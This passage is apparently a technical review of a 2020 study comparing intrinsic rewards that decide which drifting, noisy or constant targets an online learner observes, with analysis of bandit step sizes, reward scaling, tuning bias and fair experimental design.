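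*Remote Estimation of Gauss-Markov Processes over Multiple Channels* (Ornee and Sun, 2023) compares scheduling by elapsed time with scheduling by the actual error. Scheduling by the actual error works better, especially when some of the sources are highly unstable, but it requires a scheduler that can see the true signal before deciding whether to transmit it. The online learner sees a target only by using an observation on it, so rules based on elapsed time are the relevant ones for this learner.

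### The scale of the reward

Multiplying every reward by 100 has the same effect on a gradient bandit as multiplying λ by 100. The study's seven values of λ span a factor of 64, and some rewards vary by more than that within a single run. The constant's initial estimate is off by 25 on average, and an error of 25 gives a squared-error reward of 625, while a typical reward from a distractor is about 1. If all four actions are still equally likely and λ is 1/4, this one reward puts the constant's preference 156 above the others, which makes the constant e^156 times as likely to be chosen as any other action. Later rewards from the constant fall below the running average and should lower its preference, but the update is multiplied by 1 − p(a), which is so close to zero that the preference barely changes. At λ = 1/256, the same reward raises the constant's probability only from 25% to 79%, and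 the bandit can recover.

Absolute weight change is safer. With a step size of 0.5, the same first observation gives a reward of 12.5, though even λ = 1/4 raises the probability of choosing the constant to 88%. The designer can also divide all rewards by one running estimate of their typical size, which leaves the balance between actions unchanged. Dividing each action's reward by that action's average would be a mistake, because every action's reward would average 1 and the bandit would choose evenly.

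The constants in dynamic Thompson sampling are tied to a particular reward scale. Linke and colleagues started each mean estimate b at 100, to encourage early exploration, and each spread v at 10,000, but a drifter's weight change averages only about 0.15. Because its beliefs remain wider than rewards of that size, the learner cannot tell those rewards apart until it has chosen each action at least 40 times at λ = 1/4, or at least 600 times at λ = 1/256. The lower limit of 0.01 on v is also in units of squared reward, so its effect differs between the rewards being compared.

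### The bandit's step size and the need to keep looking

The bandit's step size also determines how often the system returns to a target that no longer gives reward. Suppose one action always gives zero reward and another always gives 0.146, the average weight change for a drifter at Autostep's cap. Solving the expected-change formula with rewards set to their averages gives the number of observations that the zero-reward action receives in 50,000 steps.

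| Bandit step size λ | Observations of the action that pays nothing | Its probability at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 126 | 0.03% |
| 1/32 | 780 | 0.2% |
| 1/256 | 4,300 | 2% |

The probability falls roughly as 1/(2λqt), where q is the reward of the other action and t is the number of steps. It never reaches zero, and the expected number of observations keeps growing logarithmically. This agrees with Linke and colleagues' remark that the gradient bandit samples every action infinitely often.

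These leftover observations are useful. By the earlier estimate, a distractor should get about 700 samples, but when its predictor takes a plain average, its weight change falls below the drifter's after only a handful. A bandit that responded to the rewards instantly would stop sampling the distractor far too soon. A step size near 1/32 happens to change the preferences slowly enough to give the distractor about the right number of samples.

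The learner also needs occasional looks at useless actions to notice change. Kadota and colleagues exclude from their analysis any schedule that permanently stops serving a client, because that client's cost then grows without limit. Suppose the useless action's target starts to drift at step 50,000 with variance 0.1. At λ = 1/4, the system first looks at the action after about 3,600 steps on average, when the estimate is typically off by about 19. The large weight change then lifts the action's probability from 0.03% to about 1% in a single update. At λ = 1/256, the first look comes after about 50 steps, but the target has barely moved, so the reward is small and the probability rises by less than a hundredth of its value. The system then needs thousands of steps to shift its attention.

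Setting a minimum probability for each action would shorten the delay. If the system chose at random in 2% of steps, it would observe each of four targets at least once every 200 steps on average, whatever λ is. If it otherwise observed one drifter almost all the time, the random choices would reduce that drifter's observations by 1.5% and raise its error only from 0.1 to about 0.1015.

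## Comparing the rewards on the same prediction tasks

A formula can predict which target a reward favours once the predictors have settled. While they are still learning, every choice changes the rewards that follow, so it takes an experiment to show which targets the system ends up observing. Linke and colleagues (2020) tested every reward on the same targets, with the same predictors and behaviour learners. Nobody appears to have rerun their problems with newer rewards, so theirs is still the controlled comparison to copy.

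### The design

The study compares 14 rewards. The formulas for 11 of them appear above, and the other three measure how much a predictor's own estimates vary. Variance of prediction is a running variance of the predictor's recent estimates. Uncertainty change is the absolute change in that variance from one observation to the next, and uncertainty reduction is the same difference with its sign kept. With a step size of 0.25, a smoothing rate of 0.001 and an observation at every step, variance of prediction averages about 50 for the drifter, whose estimate has to keep moving, and 0.14 for a distractor, whose estimate hardly moves once learned.

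Linke and colleagues report results for ten rewards. They left out four others for doing very badly: absolute error, the positive part of the error, the variance of the error, and uncertainty reduction. However, they sometimes write "uncertainty reduction" when they report on uncertainty change.

There are five experiments. The four-target problem and a version in which the targets swap roles each appear twice, once with fixed step sizes and once with self-adjusting predictors that use Autostep. An eight-action problem appears only with Autostep.

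The gradient bandit has seven possible step sizes and five possible rates for its running average of the reward. The fixed-step predictors share one of six step sizes, and Autostep has four possible meta step sizes. Some rewards add their own parameters, such as the two window lengths of the error derivative. Linke and colleagues ran each of over 50,000 combinations 200 times and, for each reward, reported the one with the lowest total error.

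### Reading action probabilities beside a learning curve

The study shows two plots for each reward. One has a line for each action, showing the probability that the behaviour learner chooses it over time. The probabilities add up to 1, so four lines at 0.25 mean that all four actions are equally likely. The other plot shows each target's prediction error and the average of these errors, which is the learning curve. Each point on it averages over roughly the last thousand steps.

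When the system behaves well in the four-target problem, the constant's line drops almost at once, the distractors' lines drop later, and the drifter's line climbs towards 1. On the error plot, the constant's error falls to zero, the distractors' errors approach zero slowly, and the drifter's error levels off above zero.

The action plot and the error plot can each be misleading on their own. With the error derivative as the reward and a fixed step size of 1/128, the action plot for the swapped-roles problem looked close to ideal, but the error was 0.650. With a step size of 1/4, the system chose all four actions about equally often, but the error was only 0.300. The slow predictors at 1/128 had tracked the drifter badly, which made it look rewarding. Good action choices with a high error therefore suggest a problem with the predictors.

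The error on each target matters as well as the average. With squared error as the reward and fixed step sizes, the system predicted the distractors better than it did under most other rewards, but this came with a worse estimate of the drifter.

An average over runs may also not match any single run. Suppose two targets drift, and half the runs settle on one and half on the other. The average probability is then 0.5 for each, which looks ideal, although every run neglects one drifter. Linke and colleagues therefore plotted 15 individual runs behind each average. Finally, an action whose line is near the bottom of the plot is still chosen sometimes. With probability 0.01, it gets about 500 observations in 50,000 steps, which is plenty for a distractor but far too few for a drifter.

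### Four targets

The table shows what the system observed under each reward in the four-target problem. The last column gives the errors reported in the study for self-adjusting predictors.

| Reward | Observed with fixed step sizes | Observed with self-adjusting predictors | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight change | Too much of the distractors | Mostly the drifter | 0.108 |
| Unexpected demon error | Drifter, very soon | Mostly the drifter | 0.109 |
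| Uncertainty change | Mostly the drifter, after trying the rest for longer | Mostly the drifter | 0.110 |
| Variance of prediction | Mostly the drifter, after trying the rest for longer | Mostly the drifter | not stated |
| Bayesian surprise | Too much of the distractors, close to an even spread | Mostly the drifter | not stated |
| Error derivative | Drifter on average, but runs differ | Nearly even spread | 0.124 |
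| Expected error | Drifter, very soon | Nearly even spread | not stated |
| Error reduction | Nearly even spread | No useful preference | not stated |
| Squared error | Mostly the distractors | Too much of the distractors, but runs differ | 0.292 |

Step-size change, which the study included only with self-adjusting predictors, is missing from the table. Its clearest result comes from the eight-action problem.

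Changing the predictors reversed the performance of four of the nine rewards in the table. Weight change and Bayesian surprise went from poor to near-ideal, while expected error and the error derivative went from good to useless. Whether any of these four rewards is good therefore depends on the predictors. Unexpected demon error and the two variance-based rewards directed the system to the drifter with both sets of predictors. Squared error and error reduction failed with both.

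Self-adjusting predictors roughly halved the error in every case. By comparison, the choice among the better rewards mattered little. With the error derivative as the reward, the system spread its observations almost evenly and still reached an error of 0.124. Near-ideal choices under weight change lowered that by only 13%. Using squared error as the reward did much more damage, giving an error 2.4 times that of the nearly even spread. For a problem like this one, a designer would do well to improve the predictors first and then make sure that the reward does no harm.

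The preference for the drifter was also weaker with self-adjusting predictors than with fixed ones. The system kept observing the distractors for longer, because Autostep needs a fair number of samples to detect noise.

Linke and colleagues call the error figures root mean squared errors but refer to the formula for MSE(t), which contains no root. The figures are also too small to be the root of MSE(t) as defined. The drifter's mean moves with variance 0.1 between one observation and the next prediction, so even a perfect tracker has a mean squared error of at least 0.025 over the four targets, or a root of at least 0.158. The figures could be the average of four separate roots, which can go as low as 0.08. Comparisons within the study should still hold, but someone who reruns it from the formula probably won't match the numbers.

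Linke and colleagues repeated this problem with dynamic Thompson sampling to check that the results did not depend on the gradient bandit. The results were similar, although dynamic Thompson sampling was less likely to settle on an even spread across the actions. The one notable change was that the error derivative with fixed step sizes no longer led the system to the drifter.

### Targets that swap roles

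The second problem starts the same as the first. After 50,000 steps, the targets change type without any signal to the learner, and the run continues for another 100,000 steps.

| Target | First 50,000 steps | Remaining 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | distractor | drifter |
| 2 | drifter | distractor |
| 3 | constant | drifter |
| 4 | distractor | constant |

In the second phase, the system should divide its time equally between targets 1 and 3. Target 3 is the hard one, because a system that behaved well in the first phase has almost stopped looking at it. But the switch may be easier to notice than this suggests, because the study gives each target type the same starting mean as before. If the means reset at the switch, target 3 jumps from its old value to zero, an average distance of 25, before it begins to drift.

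With self-adjusting predictors, performance recovered only under weight change and Bayesian surprise, and the system's choices were near-ideal under both. Expected error and the error derivative failed, as they had on the four targets.

Unexpected demon error, which had done well when the four targets kept fixed roles, recovered only partly when the roles changed. With fixed step sizes, the system had trouble telling the drifting target from the constant one in the first phase, and in the second it concentrated on one drifting target and neglected the other. It behaved much the same with self-adjusting predictors. The error derivative, the least stable of the good rewards in the first problem, led the system to spread its choices evenly across the actions throughout the run when step sizes were fixed.

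During the first phase, the other rewards led to almost the same behaviour as before with fixed step sizes, but with a weaker preference for the drifter. The tuning may explain this, because Linke and colleagues chose each setting by its error over the whole run. A setting that responded well to the switch could therefore be chosen even if it did worse before the switch.

### Eight actions and a jumping target

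Four actions leave little room for rewards to differ, so Linke and colleagues built a third problem for the quantitative comparison. It has eight targets, three of which need attention for the whole run:

- Three distractors have noise variances of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.
- Two constants never change.
- Two drifters have a noise variance of 0.01 and drift variances of 0.01 and 0.05.
- The jumping target stays put at most steps. At each step, it has a probability of 0.005 of moving by about 10.

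The jumping target moves once every 200 steps on average. It keeps moving in one direction until a jump would take it past 50 or −50, then reverses. Linke and colleagues intended it to mislead learners whose rewards are based on variance.

They averaged the results over 400 runs and added a baseline that picks actions uniformly at random. They left out squared error and error reduction because both had already failed.

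| Reward | What the system observed | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Weight change | The jumping target most often, then the two drifters | Lowest of all, well below uniform choice |
| Uncertainty change | Too much of the jumping target at first, near-ideal later | Final error not clearly different from the error derivative's |
| Unexpected demon error | The right three targets, but increasingly too much of the jumping one | Rising towards the end |
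| Error derivative | Drifting towards too much of the jumping target after 500,000 steps | Final error not clearly different from uncertainty change's |
| Expected error | The noisiest targets first, the jumping target only after a long time | Above weight change |
| Step-size change | The wrong targets | Final error not clearly different from uniform choice |
| Variance of prediction | The jumping target, almost always | Higher than uniform choice |
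| Bayesian surprise | The jumping target, almost always | Higher than uniform choice |

Under weight change, the system chose its targets in a sensible order. It began with the constants, whose starting errors were large, and then moved on to the two noisiest distractors. The distractor with variance 0.1 was easy to learn, so the system turned away from it early. After that, the system settled on the three moving targets. Weight change also produced the fastest learning.

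Linke and colleagues say that they cannot tell whether these choices were optimal, but the earlier result for noise-free drifters gives a rough check. The best random shares are proportional to the standard deviation of each target's movement per step. The jumping target moves by about 10 with probability 0.005, so its variance is about 0.5 per step, ten times that of the fast drifter. If the system has already learned the other five targets, it should give roughly 70% of its observations to the jumping target, 20% to the fast drifter and 10% to the slow one. Weight change produced the same order. By the same calculation, uniform choice over all eight actions leaves about four times as much squared error on these three targets as the best shares do, so this problem leaves much more room for improvement than the one with four targets.

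The system should therefore observe the jumping target most often, but it is a serious mistake to observe almost nothing else. If the system ignores the fast drifter for 10,000 steps, its estimate is typically off by about 22, nearly half the distance from the centre of the range to its edge. This is how Bayesian surprise and variance of prediction could do worse than random choice.

The poor result for Bayesian surprise is weak evidence about exact Bayesian learners, because the study's approximation fits a jumping target badly. But it matters to a designer who plans to use the same approximation, because Bayesian surprise looked as good as weight change in both smaller problems.

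### What the best setting hides

Each result above comes from the best of many settings, and the number of settings differs between rewards. With the gradient bandit and fixed step sizes, weight change has 210 settings because it has no parameters of its own, while expected error has 1,260 and the error derivative has 3,150. The more noisy averages one compares, the lower the best one tends to be by luck alone.

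*The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measured this effect for a standard algorithm on small control problems. It estimated the best settings from 250 runs each, then simulated an experiment with three runs per setting. Picking the best setting separately for each problem, as most researchers do, overstated performance several times more than picking one setting for all problems. The bias shrinks as the number of runs grows, so it should be small with 200 runs. It also works against weight change, which won despite having the fewest settings to choose from.

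The sweep picks the setting with the lowest true error, which Linke and colleagues could measure only because they simulated the targets and knew every mean. Someone designing a robot that learns from its own sensors can't measure true error, however many runs they do, so they will probably end up with a setting that is merely reasonable. For them, the share of settings that beat uniform choice may matter more than the best setting's result.

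Choosing the setting with the lowest error can also make a harmful reward look harmless. If a reward leads the system to the distractors, the lowest error may come from a setting in which the bandit hardly responds to rewards. The action plot then shows a nearly even spread, as it would if the reward ranked all the targets equally, and a reader can't tell from the plot which case it is.

Linke and colleagues argue that a reward that fails at its best setting might also fail more generally, which seems right. Success at the best setting is much weaker evidence, so they looked at other settings whenever a reward did well, and published a notebook with the complete results. Weight change still did well in these checks, since the meta step size of Autostep made little difference to the system's choices.

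### Comparisons from 2026

Blad and colleagues ran the most similar recent experiment, replacing the study's single-number predictors with a neural network. At each step the system picks one of four groups of images, and the network learns to predict the label that comes with an image from that group. In the noisy version, the environment draws a new label at random each time, from one, two, three or four classes depending on the group. Even a perfect network therefore mislabels 0%, 50%, 67% or 75% of the images, respectively.

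They compared five rewards with uniform choice, using 20 runs each. Their score is the area under the learning curve, scaled so that uniform choice scores 1 and lower is better. On a collection of small colour photographs, the scores in the noisy version were:

| Reward | Score with noisy labels |
|---|---|
| Squared gradient at the network's output | 1.34 |
| Prediction loss (a surprise reward) | 1.23 |
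| Squared gradient over all parameters | 1.07 |
| Absolute change in loss | 1.02 |
| Agreement between a sample's gradient and recent gradients | 0.99 |

The last reward is their own proposal. It avoided the noise, but only brought the system back to the level of uniform choice. Surprise was useful when there was no noise to attract the system. In a version with fixed, arbitrary labels on handwritten digits, prediction loss had the best score, 0.92.

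The experiment confirms that surprise rewards also make neural networks waste observations on noise. It cannot show which reward suits a drifting target, because none of its groups change.

Other comparisons from the same year differ more from the 2020 problems. Bhaskara and Wang tested a reward that subtracts an estimate of the irreducible error. In a grid world with some random transitions, it led to faster and more accurate learning than prediction error or visit counts. Viteri and colleagues used no learning algorithms. They calculated the optimal behaviour under six objectives or controls in 22 families of small environments, so that any failure would come from the objective rather than from poor tuning.

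### What a fair comparison must report

The comparison should include a baseline that ignores the reward. The 2020 study has one only in its eight-action problem, so in the four-target problem readers have to use the error derivative's nearly even spread of choices as a stand-in. Uniform random choice is also a fairly weak baseline. With a step size of 1, the average squared error on the drifter is 0.25 when the learner takes the four targets in strict rotation and 0.4 when it chooses at random. A reward should therefore beat rotation as well as random choice to justify its added complexity. *Adaptive Exploration for Data-Efficient General Value Function Evaluations* (2024), which uses drifter and distractor signals in a simulated set of rooms, included both random and rotation baselines.

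A schedule that uses the true noise and drift variances would serve as an upper reference. The learner could not follow it, but comparing a reward with it would show how much of the possible gain the reward achieves.

Every baseline and every reward needs the same amount of tuning. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a guide that Martha White and Adam White of the 2020 study wrote with two colleagues, shows how unequal tuning can mislead. It reruns a well-known comparison on a simulated running robot, in which a new algorithm called SAC had beaten an older one called DDPG. With 30 runs instead of 5, SAC's average was lower than in the original paper. SAC matched its original average only with an added phase of 10,000 random actions, which was in the published code but not in the paper. With proper tuning, DDPG was competitive with SAC and probably better when neither algorithm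 had the random phase.

The guide also recommends comparing algorithms on the same random events and reporting the difference between them for each run. This suits the prediction tasks unusually well because the targets move in the same way whatever the system observes, so an experimenter can generate 200 drift paths once and run every reward on all of them. If the drifter happens to move a lot on one path, the error rises for every reward, and this effect largely cancels out of the difference. Only such a comparison could settle a gap as small as the one between 0.108 for weight change and 0.109 for unexpected demon error. Even then, the size of the gap should count for more than its statistical significance, since a 1% difference is too small to justify choosing one reward over another.

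For the eight-action problem, Linke and colleagues call two final errors significantly different if their 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. This is stricter than a test at the 5% level. If the intervals are equally wide and the runs independent, the difference must be at least 2.8 times its own standard error, which happens by chance about once in 200 comparisons. That is strict enough for comparing each of the eight rewards with uniform choice, where a standard correction for multiple comparisons requires a chance of at most one in 160. It is not quite strict enough for comparing all nine curves with each other, because with 36 pairs the limit is one in 720.

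The scale of the rewards also matters, because a larger reward has the same effect on the gradient bandit as a larger step size. Linke and colleagues therefore tried seven step sizes. Blad and colleagues divided each reward by a running average of its size during the first tenth of training, then kept the divisor fixed. Updating it throughout training would have hidden the decline in reward that shows when the learner has nothing more to learn from a target.

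Experimenters should tune the settings on different problems from the ones they report results on, as *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) recommends for reinforcement learning in general. The 2020 study tuned and scored every reward on the same problem. Choosing the settings on the four-target problem and keeping them for the version in which the roles swap would be a more realistic test, because a deployed learner cannot retune before its sensors change.

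The same paper notes that rankings can depend on how long the experiment runs. In the eight-action problem, the error under the unexpected demon error reward was still rising at the end, so that reward would have looked worse after a longer run and better after a shorter one. Experimenters should therefore publish the whole learning curve and state the run length next to any single score.

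## Tracing why similar rewards give different learning curves

Several results in the 2020 comparison look contradictory unless we consider which part of the system changed. Linke and colleagues varied one parameter at a time and retuned all the others. These sweeps narrow down the causes but rarely identify them conclusively, because retuning changes the rest of the system too. The steady-state formulas explain some of what the sweeps leave unclear, and they suggest experiments that would confirm or refute each explanation.

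### Weight change with fixed and with adapted step sizes

Rewarding weight change, α|δ|, led the system to the distractors when step sizes were fixed and to the drifter when Autostep set them. A fixed, shared α only rescales the absolute error, |δ|. For example, a gradient bandit with step size 1/4 that receives weight change at α = 1/4 makes exactly the same choices as one with step size 1/16 that receives absolute error. The fixed-step result for weight change is therefore a result about absolute error, a reward the study left out of its plots because it did badly.

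Even with fixed step sizes, weight change does not always favour noise. If the system observes both targets at every step, the drifter's average squared error is ξ²/(2ασ²) times the distractor's. With the study's variances, the two errors are equal at α = 0.05, and the drifter gives the larger reward below that, as it does for three of the six fixed step sizes in the sweep. But the drifter's steady squared error is 1.6 at α = 1/32, against 0.23 at α = 1/4, so choosing the step size with the lowest error tends to rule out the settings that produce good choices.

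Autostep removes this conflict because it gives each target its own step size. The cleanest test of that explanation is to switch off only the adaptation. With a meta step size κ of 0, Autostep keeps every step size at 0.5, and the weight-change reward is 0.46 for a distractor and 0.15 for the drifter. With any positive κ, the distractor's reward should eventually fall below the drifter's, though at κ = 0.01 this takes at least 108 observations. The study's grid included κ = 0, but its plot shows only 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The system came to prefer the drifter at all three, though more slowly at smaller values.

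Linke and colleagues take this as evidence that using weight change does not just move the tuning problem into the step-size method. That seems right for Autostep, but it depends on Autostep's normalisation. *Learning Feature Relevance Through Step Size Adaptation in Temporal-Difference Learning* (2019) tested two relatives of IDBD that lack this normalisation on predicting future signals. For one, the best meta step size changed with the initial step size. The other was insensitive to the meta step size over a broad range, but it never matched the ordinary method at its best initial step size.

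Step sizes also have to adapt in the right direction. Degris and colleagues plotted the step sizes of two weights, one of which should stay at zero while the other keeps flipping sign. The best step sizes were 0 for the first and about 0.33 for the second. RMSProp moved both step sizes together, and in two of three runs it finished further from the best pair than it had started. This does not predict that RMSProp would fail on the four targets, because they do not share one prediction error as the two weights do. But replacing Autostep with RMSProp would be a good second control, since it would show whether rewarding weight change works only with correct step sizes or with any that adapt.

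### Expected error and unexpected demon error

Unexpected demon error is expected error divided by the errors' long-run standard deviation. The two rewards led to similar choices with fixed step sizes, but with Autostep only unexpected demon error still led the learner to favour the drifter.

Linke and colleagues tried several values of the smoothing rate β for expected error with Autostep, and none worked. The system preferred the constant at the four smallest values and the distractors at the two largest, 0.01 and 0.1.

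Once the distractor's step size has fallen to α_d while the drifter's stays at 0.5, expected error ranks the drifter above the distractor only if β is below about two-thirds of α_d, or about 0.007 when α_d = 0.01. A larger β leaves too much of the distractor's noise in the average. Autostep keeps lowering α_d, so the largest β that works keeps shrinking too.

A smaller β creates the other problem. The constant's first estimate is off by 25 on average, and at α = 0.5 its errors add up to 50 before they vanish. When β is tiny, the running average is close to a plain average, so after n observations the constant's reward is still 50/n, while the drifter's is about 0.5/√n. If the system observes both equally often, the constant gives the higher reward until each has had about 9,800 observations, which takes most of a 50,000-step run.

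Unexpected demon error divides out the size of those early errors. With β = 0.1, the constant gives a reward of less than 0.01 after 50 observations, a well-learned distractor gives 0.18, and the drifter gives 0.30.

Linke and colleagues explain the difference another way. They write that the drifter's variance looks small at first and proves large only after many steps, while the learner estimates the distractors' variance quickly. They call the resulting behaviour "perhaps a bit accidental". Their text describes the denominator as the standard deviation of the *target*, but the printed formula uses the *error*. A drifter's samples spread more as it wanders, so if the denominator were the target's standard deviation, the drifter would lose its lead over the distractors after a couple of dozen observations. The drifter's errors do not spread. At α = 0.5, their standard deviation stays at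 0.37 if the system observes the drifter constantly, against 1.0 for the distractor, so only the printed formula can explain a preference that lasts for the whole run.

The drifter's higher reward is an accident of the cap on Autostep's step size. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the errors, so the reward depends on how long they keep the same sign. At α = 0.5, the estimate lags behind the drifter and the errors persist. With a step size of 1, which is ideal for a noise-free drifter, consecutive errors would be independent, as they are for the distractor, and both targets would give a reward of 0.18. Raising the cap from 0.5 to 1 would test this directly. If this account is right, predicting the drifter better would remove the extra reward that leads the system to observe it.

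### Unexpected demon error after the targets swap roles

With fixed step sizes, unexpected demon error led the system to neglect one of the two new drifters after the switch. Linke and colleagues wrote in an August 2020 draft that it "correctly" focused on one drifter, but the journal version fixes this to "incorrectly".

The sweep of β shows a trade-off. A large β produced the right choices in phase one, but in phase two the system mostly observed one drifter. A smaller β gave the lowest error, but the system observed the constant too often before the switch, and afterwards it observed a distractor too often and both drifters too rarely.

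The extra observations of the constant can be explained by its higher reward. With a tiny β, a constant that starts with any error gives about 25% more reward than a drifter after the same number of observations, whatever their shared step size and however large the starting error. The extra distractor observations may come from the switch itself. If the means restart there, the old drifter jumps back to zero. A slow average retains the effect of that jump for thousands of observations, and the learner divides it by the small standard deviation from when the target was drifting.

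The same long memory causes the system to fixate on one drifter. Under weight change, the reward for visiting a neglected drifter grows for as long as the neglect lasts, which draws the system back. Under unexpected demon error, the standard deviation grows along with the errors, so a drifter that the system visits in one step out of ten eventually gives about as much reward per visit as one it visits nearly always. A long absence raises the reward only until the variance catches up. The two new drifters also keep old variances from when one was a distractor and the other a constant. The old variance fades sooner for the drifter that the system observes more often, so that drifter gives more reward and the system observes it even more.

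An experimenter could test this by replacing the whole-run variance with one that gradually gives less weight to older data, and by plotting the split between the two drifters for each run. The whole-run variance is also the most obvious possible cause of the late rise in error under this reward in the eight-action problem, where the system gradually shifted towards the jumping target, but nobody appears to have tested that.

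### The window of the error derivative

The error derivative compares the latest τ squared errors of a target with τ squared errors from about η observations earlier. In the four-target problem with fixed step sizes, only η = 1000 with τ = 100 led to good choices. Linke and colleagues count this as one setting out of twelve, though their grid and plot contain fifteen. Most other settings made the learner choose uniformly or focus on the distractors. No window worked on the switched problem.

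The step-size sweep is a better clue than the windows. With fast predictors the system chose almost uniformly, and with slow ones it strongly favoured the drifter. Error was lowest at α = 1/32. The table gives the steady-state reward for the drifter divided by that for a distractor, assuming that the system observes both at every step.

| Shared step size | Weight change | Error derivative (η = 1000, τ = 100) | Drifter's squared error |
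|---|---|---|---|
| 1/128 | 2.5 | 51 | 6.43 |
| 1/64 | 1.8 | 21 | 3.23 |
| 1/32 | 1.3 | 8.2 | 1.63 |
| 1/16 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 0.83 |
| 1/8 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.43 |
| 1/4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.23 |

The drifter gives more reward only when a slow predictor lags far behind it, so the reward reflects the predictor's slowness. This also explains why no window worked with Autostep, which keeps the drifter's step size at 0.5.

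The count of successful windows may be misleading, however. At α = 1/32, the same calculation gives the drifter 6.3 times the reward of a distractor for τ = 25 and 4.6 times for τ = 10, so several of the windows counted as failures should rank the targets correctly. The study plotted each window at the settings that gave the lowest error, and for many windows those settings may have combined a fast predictor with a bandit that barely responded. Holding α at 1/32 and varying only the window would show whether the failures came from the window or from the chosen settings.

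The long window also delays the reward, which stays at zero until both windows are full. The study puts this at 1,000 steps, but by the formula each target needs 1,101 observations of its own, or about 4,400 steps of uniform choice. This delay gives the predictors plenty of samples of the constant and the distractors before the system develops any preference. The windows also require storing 1,101 errors per target, which fits poorly with the aim of an online learner that keeps no history.

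### Good choices with bad predictions

On the switched problem, Linke and colleagues found the same mismatch between choices and errors under unexpected demon error as under the error derivative:

| Reward | Step size 1/128 | Step size 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected demon error | 1.376, choices closer to ideal | 0.313 |
| Error derivative | 0.650, choices fairly close to ideal | 0.300, uniform choice |

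The drifter's steady squared error is 28 times larger at 1/128 than at 1/4, and no allocation of observations can make up for that. As Linke and colleagues argue, a designer should not slow the predictors down to make them easier for the behaviour learner to follow.

Unexpected demon error did twice as badly as the error derivative at the same step size, which is odd because both led to roughly sensible choices. The constant target may be responsible. At α = 1/128, an estimate that starts 25 away is still off by 2.4 after 300 observations. The error derivative makes the system observe every target 1,101 times, which leaves an error of about 0.004, whereas unexpected demon error lets it move on early. In the four-target problem, unexpected demon error was the only reward that left any visible error on the constant. Separate error curves for each target would show whether this is the cause.

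A more general way to separate choices from predictions is to record the sequence of actions from one run, replay it on the same drift paths, and let different predictors learn from the resulting samples. This works because observing a target does not affect how it moves. If the choices from the slow run were good, Autostep predictors trained on them should beat Autostep predictors trained on a uniform sequence. If they do not, the plot of action probabilities made the choices look better than they were. Replaying uniform choices with slow predictors shows how much of the error comes from the predictors alone.

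### Bayesian surprise on a target that jumps

With Autostep, Bayesian surprise and weight change led to similar choices on both four-target problems, as their theoretical connection suggests. The choices differed on the eight-action problem, where the system rewarded with Bayesian surprise became stuck on the jumping target.

Linke and colleagues attribute this to their noise model, which treats every target as Gaussian with a slowly changing variance. Between jumps, the estimated variance falls to its minimum of 0.01. When the target then jumps by 10, an estimate with α = 0.5 moves by 5, and the reward is 25/0.02, or 1,250. The table compares this reward with weight change and with the information gain of a learner that knows the jumping target's rule. It assumes a noise variance of 0.01 for the jumping target, the same as for the drifting targets.

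| Reward | First look after a jump | Jumping target, average per step | Fast drifter, average per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight change | 5 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Bayesian surprise, floor 0.01 | 1,250 | 8.3 | 1.0 |
| Information gain with the correct model | 7.6 | 0.06 | 0.96 |

With the wrong model, the jump gives a reward more than 160 times what a learner with the correct model would gain from it. A reward of that size is also too large for the gradient bandit, because even at the smallest step size, 1/256, one such reward raises an action's probability from 1/8 to about 95%.

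The correct model would not reproduce the success of weight change, though. It rates the jumping target far below the fast drifter, because information gain hardly depends on how far the target moved, while measured error depends on it heavily. Weight change falls between the two. By the averages in the table, weight change should have slightly favoured the fast drifter, yet in the study the system observed the jumping target most often. A burst of reward probably affects the bandit's choices differently from a steady reward with the same average, but the published plots cannot confirm this.

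Part of the gap between the two rewards comes from squaring rather than from the noise model. In theory, Bayesian surprise equals the *squared* change, but the study tested the *absolute* change. One jump of 10 and a hundred random steps of size 1 both give squared changes totalling 100, but their absolute changes total 10 and 100 respectively. Compared with absolute change, squared change therefore favours the jumping target over the drifting ones.

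The choice of measure matters even for exact Bayesian learners. In the four-coin example from Viteri and colleagues, information favoured the full answer and absolute change the partial one. The Brier and Hellinger rewards split the same way. The Brier reward, which sums the squared changes in the probabilities, gives 0.94 for the full answer and 0.44 for the partial one. The Hellinger reward, which squares the changes in the square roots of the probabilities, gives 1.5 and 1.76. Both square changes, so squaring alone does not guarantee the right preference. With information or the Brier reward, the expected total depends only on where the beliefs end up, while with absolute change or the Hellinger reward it also depends on the path they take.

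A useful test would add a third reward equal to 50 times the squared weight change, which is what Bayesian surprise becomes when the variance is at its floor. If the system fixates on the jumping target under this reward too, the squaring and the scale are enough to explain the failure, and a better variance estimate will not fix it. The floor should also be checked in any rerun. The formula sets it at 0.01, but the list of settings includes a "tolerance" for Bayesian surprise between 0.00001 and 0.001. If the tolerance is the floor, the rewards were at least ten times larger than a floor of 0.01 would give.

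### Changing the bandit

Linke and colleagues reported results with dynamic Thompson sampling only for the four-target problem, where weight change again depended on self-adjusting predictors. The evidence that unexpected demon error fails after the switch and that Bayesian surprise fails on the jumping target therefore comes only from the gradient bandit.

They suggest that dynamic Thompson sampling settles on uniform choice less often because it tries to find the single best action, while the gradient bandit divides its time between actions with similar preferences. The gradient bandit is therefore a harsher test of a reward that differs little between targets.

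Only the error derivative with fixed step sizes did notably worse, and the empty windows may explain why. With the gradient bandit, the system chooses evenly among actions while every reward is zero, so the windows fill at about the same time. Under dynamic Thompson sampling, the action whose window fills first starts to give a reward while the others still give exactly zero. At a decay rate of 1/64, the beliefs about the other actions have by then narrowed to a width of about 0.002 around zero, while a distractor's full window gives a reward of around 0.016. The system would then stay with the first target to give a reward, and the remaining windows would hardly ever fill. Withholding the reward until every window is full would show whether this is the cause.

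### Symptoms, likely causes and checks

Most of these checks need only a log of the choices, rewards and step sizes, so they also work on a physical robot. Checks that use the true mean or the true error need a simulation.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Near-uniform choice | The actions pay about the same, or tuning selected a bandit that barely responds | Log the average reward of each action. If the averages differ, multiply the bandit's step size by ten |
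| Fixation on noisy targets | The reward contains irreducible error, or a predictor still has a large step size on noise | Plot the step sizes. Add a pure-noise target whose mean the predictor already knows |
| Fixation on a constant | A slow running average still holds the first errors | Start the constant's estimate at its true mean and see whether the preference disappears |
| Fixation on one of two drifters | Neglect does not raise the reward for long, or an old variance holds one reward down | Plot single runs. Replace the whole-run variance with one that forgets |
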